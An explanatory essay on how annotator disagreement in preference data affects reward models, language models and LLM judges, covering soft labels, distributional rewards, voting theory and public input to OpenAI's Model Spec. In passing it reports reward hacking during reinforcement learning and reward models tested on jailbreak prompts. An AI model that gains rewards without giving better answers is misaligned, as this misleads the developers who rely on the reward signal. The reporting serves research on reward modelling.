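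None of these studies gave experts and ordinary annotators the same task, so they can't show how much expertise reduces disagreement. Comparing their percentages with MultiPref's would be misleading, since four annotators have more chances to disagree than two. The financial experts still disagreed on 29% of pairs with only two people judging each one, so seniority doesn't seem to eliminate disagreement.

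Expertise should help most with factual errors, which Zhang and colleagues found in 14% of diverging pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. A physician can spot a wrong dose that a crowdworker would miss, but has no special authority on how long a response should be and can't supply facts that the user left out. Professional training can even add disagreements, since psychiatrists, for example, have theories of good care that most crowdworkers lack. A project would benefit from having two or three experts label a few dozen responses and explain every disagreement before it pays for more experts, because some of the disagreements will probably come from the questions.

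## What to train a model on when its labellers disagree

Suppose six of ten annotators prefer a blunt reply and four prefer a gentle one. A developer who wants to train a reward model has to turn those ten votes into numbers. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a reward *r* and assumes that

*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

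If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%.

Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded votes as probable as possible. If the developer keeps all ten votes, the best fit gives the blunt reply a 60% chance of being preferred, which requires a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the developer keeps only a single majority label for the blunt reply, the best fit is 100%, which no finite gap can produce. In practice, other examples and the limits of training keep the gap finite, but the reward model still trains on the same label that a unanimous vote would have produced.

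### From the reward to the answers

Even if the gap stays at 0.41, the finished language model may not reflect the split. Developers train the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from its original behavior. In theory, optimal training multiplies the original odds of the blunt reply by exp(gap/*β*), where *β* is the strength of the penalty. If the two replies were equally likely at first, the model gives the blunt reply 60% of the time when *β* is 1. When *β* is 0.1, the odds rise to 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, and it gives the blunt reply 98% of the time.

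*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) makes this point with a 51 to 49 split. Without any penalty, even an accurate reward model leads the language model to give only the majority's response. The paper proposes a different penalty that makes the language model give each response about as often as annotators prefer it.

That could suit requests for poems, where variety is welcome, but it suits other questions less well. A user who wants a gentle reply would get one only four times in ten, and a model asked about a fracture should not give the minority's diagnosis 40% of the time.

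### Options for a six-to-four vote

| Option | What the reward model can learn from the vote | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the pair | Nothing | Fewer examples, and no guidance on disputed subjects |
| Majority label | The blunt reply is better | The four other votes are lost |
| Soft label of 60% | The blunt reply is slightly better | The developer has to keep every vote |
| Annotator-specific model | Who prefers which reply | Annotators' identities, and many labels from each |
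| Distributional reward | How good each reply is on average, and how much opinions of it vary | A more complex model that needs extra information |
| Rewritten guideline or prompt | The result of a new vote on a clearer question | New labels |

A soft label is the share of annotators who chose a response. Training on it is equivalent to training on each vote as a separate example, with the same total weight for each pair. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that this is the natural target because classifiers already produce a probability for each label. But a soft label from a few people is a rough estimate. If the population splits 60 to 40, four annotators will be unanimous about 16% of the time.

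Dropping disputed pairs is less cautious than it seems, because the reward model will still have to score blunt and gentle replies when the developer uses it. It will then extrapolate from the pairs everybody agreed on, and those pairs may have little to do with tone.

### How reward models score disputed pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models can distinguish split votes from clear ones. They trained models based on Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, and examined 500 held-out pairs of responses from each of their two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They trained one model to predict HelpSteer2's aggregated helpfulness scores. The average gap between its scores for the two responses was 1.57 points when annotators agreed, 1.34 when they had significant but opposite preferences, and 0.86 when most considered the pair a tie. The model therefore scored pairs with sharp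 disagreement more like pairs with a clear winner than like ties.

Training on every annotator's label made the models less decisive overall. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, the average probability that a Bradley-Terry model assigned to its favored response fell from 79% to 67%. But the models still scored the two responses about as far apart on disputed pairs as on agreed ones.

Zhang and colleagues also measured this with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen disputed pair gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation 1. Bradley-Terry models scored 0.46 on MultiPref with majority labels and 0.44 with all labels when a small reward gap was counted as a sign of disagreement.

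Scores below 0.5 mean that disputed pairs tended to have slightly larger gaps than agreed ones. This may be because the disputed pairs in this test all involved significant preferences, while agreed pairs could involve slight ones. The two responses in a disputed pair may therefore differ more in length or format, which can affect a reward model's scores.

### Why pooling preferences works like an election

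Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, explain what a reward model learns when it has no information about why people differ. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't available to the reward model, such as the annotator's income or understanding of "helpful". They prove that when hidden context affects the labels, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average probability of being preferred to the other responses.

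The main idea of the proof is that, without extra constraints on the rewards, training reaches its best fit when each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A response with a higher reward has more predicted wins, so ranking by reward is the same as ranking by wins. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can assign any reward to any response.

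The Borda winner can differ from the majority's favorite. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red first, green second and blue third, while three people rank blue first, red second and green third. Red is the Borda winner, even though most of the people rank blue first.

| | Votes against red | Votes against green | Votes against blue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
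| Red | – | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | 3 | – | 6 |
| Green | 0 | – | 2 | 2 |

Red wins the Borda count, although three of the five people like blue best. *Jackpot!* calls this counterintuitive, but red is a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last and two people rank blue last. The result also depends on whether green is an option, which is harder to defend. Without green, blue would beat red by three votes to two. A developer can therefore change which response wins by changing the other responses that annotators see.

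Taking a majority vote on each pair before training would give blue, which beats both other colors. This is one advantage of majority labels over keeping every vote, but it disappears if the majorities form a cycle, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a theoretical result that such cycles become almost certain as the number of annotators grows. It also cites a proof that training follows majority choices when a single evaluator labels each comparison, so the Borda result depends partly on how a project collects its labels.

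Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences. If the three people who like blue claimed to prefer green to red, blue would still get 6 votes, but green would get 5 and red only 4. Paid annotators may have little reason to do this, but users who know that their feedback shapes a chatbot's politics might.

### Votes leave out how much people care

In another example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot helps students apply to college. Most of its users don't need information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to the 20% who need it and −1 point to everybody else. It is worth 1.2 points on average, but 80% of users would vote against including it, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

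Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many comparisons it uses. Their theorem assumes that each person always votes for the response they like better. Some randomness in people's choices can help. If the 80% barely care and choose the reply without the grant information only 55% of the time, while the students who need the information always choose the reply that includes it, that reply gets 56% of the votes.

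*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) gives a limit on how bad the Borda winner can be when people choose this way and benefits range from 0 to 1. If people choose the best possible response over the worst only 73% of the time, the highest average benefit of any response is at most 1.17 times that of the Borda winner. If the odds of choosing the best over the worst are 22,000 to 1, the limit rises to 25 times.

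Asking people how much they care would address the problem more directly. MultiPref does this by distinguishing slight from significant preferences. But this also gives more influence to people who exaggerate, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Rewards with a spread

A distributional reward model predicts a range of rewards for each response in place of one number. In the version that Siththaranjan and colleagues call mean-and-variance, each response has an average reward *μ* and a standard deviation *σ*, and

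*P*(A preferred to B) = Φ((*μ*_A − *μ*_B) / √(*σ*_A² + *σ*_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A Bradley-Terry model can express a 60 to 40 split only as a small gap. A distributional model can also express it as a large gap between responses that divide opinion.

Zhang and colleagues improved on this method by using ties and the difference between slight and significant preferences, and by training the model to match the whole distribution of labels. On MultiPref, their model separated disputed from agreed pairs with an AUROC of 0.615, compared with 0.458 for a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels. It predicted which response annotators preferred just as accurately, at 66%. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicted the distribution of the five possible scores improved AUROC by a similar amount, to 0.648, but was about two percentage points less accurate than Bradley-Terry.

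An AUROC of 0.615 is still low. It means the model ranks a disputed pair above an agreed one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The comparison also somewhat overstates the model's advantage, because Nemotron, a larger reward model that gives a single score, had an AUROC of 0.40 and would have scored 0.60 if its large score gaps had been treated as the sign of disagreement. A developer could use distributional scores to choose which pairs to send to more annotators, but the scores are too unreliable to decide which individual pairs are controversial.

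*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that comparisons between responses alone cannot determine the scale of a model's scores. For example, a gap of 1 between two responses' average scores, with a combined standard deviation of 4, predicts a 60 to 40 split in votes, and so does a gap of 0.25 with a standard deviation of 1. The paper's method adds two labels for each response, recording whether it is better than a low standard and whether it is better than a high one. With Llama-3.2-3B trained on MultiPref, this raised accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark from 73% for an ordinary distributional model to between 78% and 82%. But the extra labels came from other AI models, so some of the gain may come from copying those models' judgments and not from a better account of human disagreement.

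A distributional reward can also make a model less likely to favor harmful responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response above the safe one for 25% of the prompts. A distributional model did so for only 13% when it scored each response by the bottom 1% of its predicted range, though its accuracy in recognizing helpful responses was two points lower. When the same model scored responses by their average reward, the figure rose to 32%, so the improvement came from using the low end of the range.

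Such caution makes sense when some annotators consider a response dangerous. When they differ only in taste, it would penalize any reply that some people strongly dislike, and so favor bland replies.

### A model of each annotator

If the developer knows who gave each label, a model can learn individual preferences. Xu and Jurgens describe several ways to do this. The oldest, from Philip Dawid and Allan Skene in 1979, assumes that every item has one true label. It alternates between estimating the true labels and estimating each annotator's error rates, using each estimate to improve the other. This suits questions about fractures, but it treats an annotator's consistent preference for gentle replies as error.

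Newer methods predict each person's label without assuming that a true label exists. Some give every annotator a separate output on top of a shared model, which requires many labels per person. Others represent each annotator by a short list of numbers and can handle thousands of people with few labels each. Jury learning predicts how particular people would vote and lets the developer choose who sits on the jury, so the developer has to state openly whose preferences count.

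A common shortcut is to use group membership instead of individual labels, but Xu and Jurgens report that adding demographic information may help only a little. New users are also a problem because the model has no labels from them, so the product would have to ask about their preferences or infer them from earlier conversations.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) compared majority labels, soft labels and separate outputs for each annotator in classifying posts as hateful, offensive or neither. Soft labels were not significantly more accurate than majority labels on any group of disputed posts. The annotator-specific model was the least accurate on disputed posts overall, but it was less confident in its errors. When it misclassified a post on the border between hateful and offensive, its average confidence was 50%, compared with 65% for soft labels and 71% for majority labels.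 The model averaged its predictions for the annotators to reach a final answer, which lost much of the benefit of modeling them separately.

### What happens to the finished model

Most of these results concern reward models or classifiers. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested the effect on language models themselves. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender on a five-point scale, with about three people rating each response. They then trained seven language models with five versions of the toxicity ratings and measured how much less toxic the models' answers became.

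| How the researchers handled disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings | −0.229 |
| Took the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Used one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Kept only unanimous cases | −0.039 |

Dropping disputed responses did worst by far, probably because it left so little data. Raters disagreed on 85% of the 1,761 responses, so only about 260 remained. Majority voting did hardly better than using one person's rating.

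Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information, but their results support a slightly different conclusion. Averaging worked almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it also discards the record of who disagreed. The useful information lost in the majority vote was probably the strength of people's judgments. For ratings of 3, 3 and 5, the majority is 3, but the average is about 3.7 because one person saw something very toxic. Consistent with this, training on a five-point scale reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.198 for a yes-or-no scale.

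How the researchers combined ratings also mattered more than whose ratings they used. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's, which is less than half the difference between keeping every rating and taking the majority. But toxicity is an easy case because most people want less of it. The experiment doesn't show whether a model trained on every rating serves people with unusual tastes any better. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers, and its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time.

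Fang and colleagues compared majority and soft labels by training reward models on MultiPref and using them to train a small language model. They scored its answers with a larger reward model. When the reward models were only used to pick the best of several ready-made answers, both kinds of label did about equally well. During reinforcement learning, the language model soon got worse when trained with either majority labels or an ordinary distributional reward. Fang and colleagues blame reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high rewards without giving better answers. Soft labels seem safer because their smaller gaps give a model less to exploit.

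A third approach weights annotators by reliability. *RE-PO* (2025) estimated a reliability for each of MultiPref's 227 annotators while training language models on their labels. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which another model compares responses, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B. These are useful gains, but an annotator with consistent but unusual preferences can look unreliable and so be given less weight. The benchmark can't detect the loss of those preferences if the judging model favours the same responses as the majority.

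When annotators understand "helpful" differently, Ghafouri and colleagues would rather rewrite the guideline and collect new labels than personalize the model. None of these experiments tested that approach. A good test would spend the same budget on clearer instructions for annotators for one model and on more labels for another, then ask people to compare the two models.

### Judges that pick a winner

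Developers increasingly use language models to judge other models' responses. Ideally, such a judge would call more ties when people disagree. Zhang and colleagues found that a model given a widely used judging prompt picked a winner for 73% of the MultiPref pairs on which annotators agreed and 76% of those on which they sharply disagreed. On HelpSteer2, both figures were 65%. Newer judges may do better.

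When one response complied with a disputed request and the other refused, the judge chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When both refused, responses that encouraged the user to seek professional help usually won, and those that plainly said they couldn't comply usually lost. For ambiguous prompts, answers that covered several interpretations averaged 8.5 out of 10, while requests for clarification averaged 6.9. A model that its developer wants to ask before guessing will therefore score lower, whether or not users are happier with it.

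Zhang and colleagues used a distributional reward model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real users' requests. For 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the benchmark's judge always preferred the ones that complied. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing such prompts from general benchmarks. This makes scores fairer, but the benchmarks then no longer test how models handle disputed requests. A separate test could score responses to those requests against the developer's written policy.

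Asking the judge the same question many times isn't a reliable way to detect disagreement. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) compared this with asking a model what share of people would choose each label. Repeated answers predicted the majority's label better, but the stated shares predicted disagreement better. A developer who wants to predict both the majority's label and disagreement should test each separately.

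### Asking for the values behind a vote

A project can ask people for their reasons instead of inferring them from votes. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman tried this in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) with 500 people chosen to represent the US population. Each person considered one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about an abortion. The procedure had four steps.

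1. GPT-4 interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should pay attention to when answering. If the participant gave a slogan, it asked what good the slogan was meant to protect, or about a time when the participant had acted on it.
2. The program summarized the answer as a "values card", a short list of things to attend to, which the participant could correct.
3. GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one participant's value to another's. Other participants said whether the person in the story had become wiser.
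4. If a majority said yes, the program drew an arrow from the first value to the second for that kind of situation. The result was a "moral graph" with 85 values and 100 arrows.

The program ranked the values with PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages. A value ranks highly if arrows lead to it from other highly ranked values, so a vote for one value also helps any value that people consider wiser than it. "Informed autonomy", the value expressed most often by women who had considered an abortion, rose towards the top as more votes came in. It slipped slightly when the researchers counted only direct votes.

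The median participant took 15 minutes, and 89% thought their own value ended up in a fair position. Klingefjord and colleagues found that many conflicts went away once people replaced slogans with what they cared about, or noticed that two values applied to different situations, much as the turkey rules stopped conflicting once they included the sauce. The researchers left out about 4% of cases in which a conflict remained.

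The stories are the weakest part, because GPT-4 wrote them to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and participants may have been agreeing with a persuasive story. Showing other participants an equally persuasive story for the opposite change would test this. The study also covered only three questions and one country, which is a narrow basis for a method meant to guide models used around the world. It produced a graph but did not show that a model trained on it gives better answers.

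*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), an earlier project at Anthropic, trained a model to follow written principles drawn from the public's suggestions. Klingefjord and colleagues object that this process favors vague statements that few would oppose, such as choosing the response with "the most good qualities". Annotators cannot settle a disagreement with a principle that vague.

### Disagreement as a reason to change the rules

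OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described pilot studies with about 1,000 people as preparation for using broader public input. *Collective alignment* (2025) then reported that more than 1,000 people surveyed around the world largely agreed with the Model Spec, and that OpenAI had changed it in response to some of the disagreements.

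According to a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, participants in the study ranked several responses, then explained their rankings by rating six criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"). If two people ranked a blunt reply differently, their ratings can show what they disagree about. Participants could also add their own criteria, but these are harder to use because only the person who wrote each one rated it.

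In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI describes the Spec as evolving and says it is investing in further public feedback of this kind. The company still decides which disagreements lead to a change, and people who lose the argument have to use a model that follows the new rule. But they can read the rule and object to it, which is difficult when a preference is expressed only as a number, such as a reward gap of 0.41.
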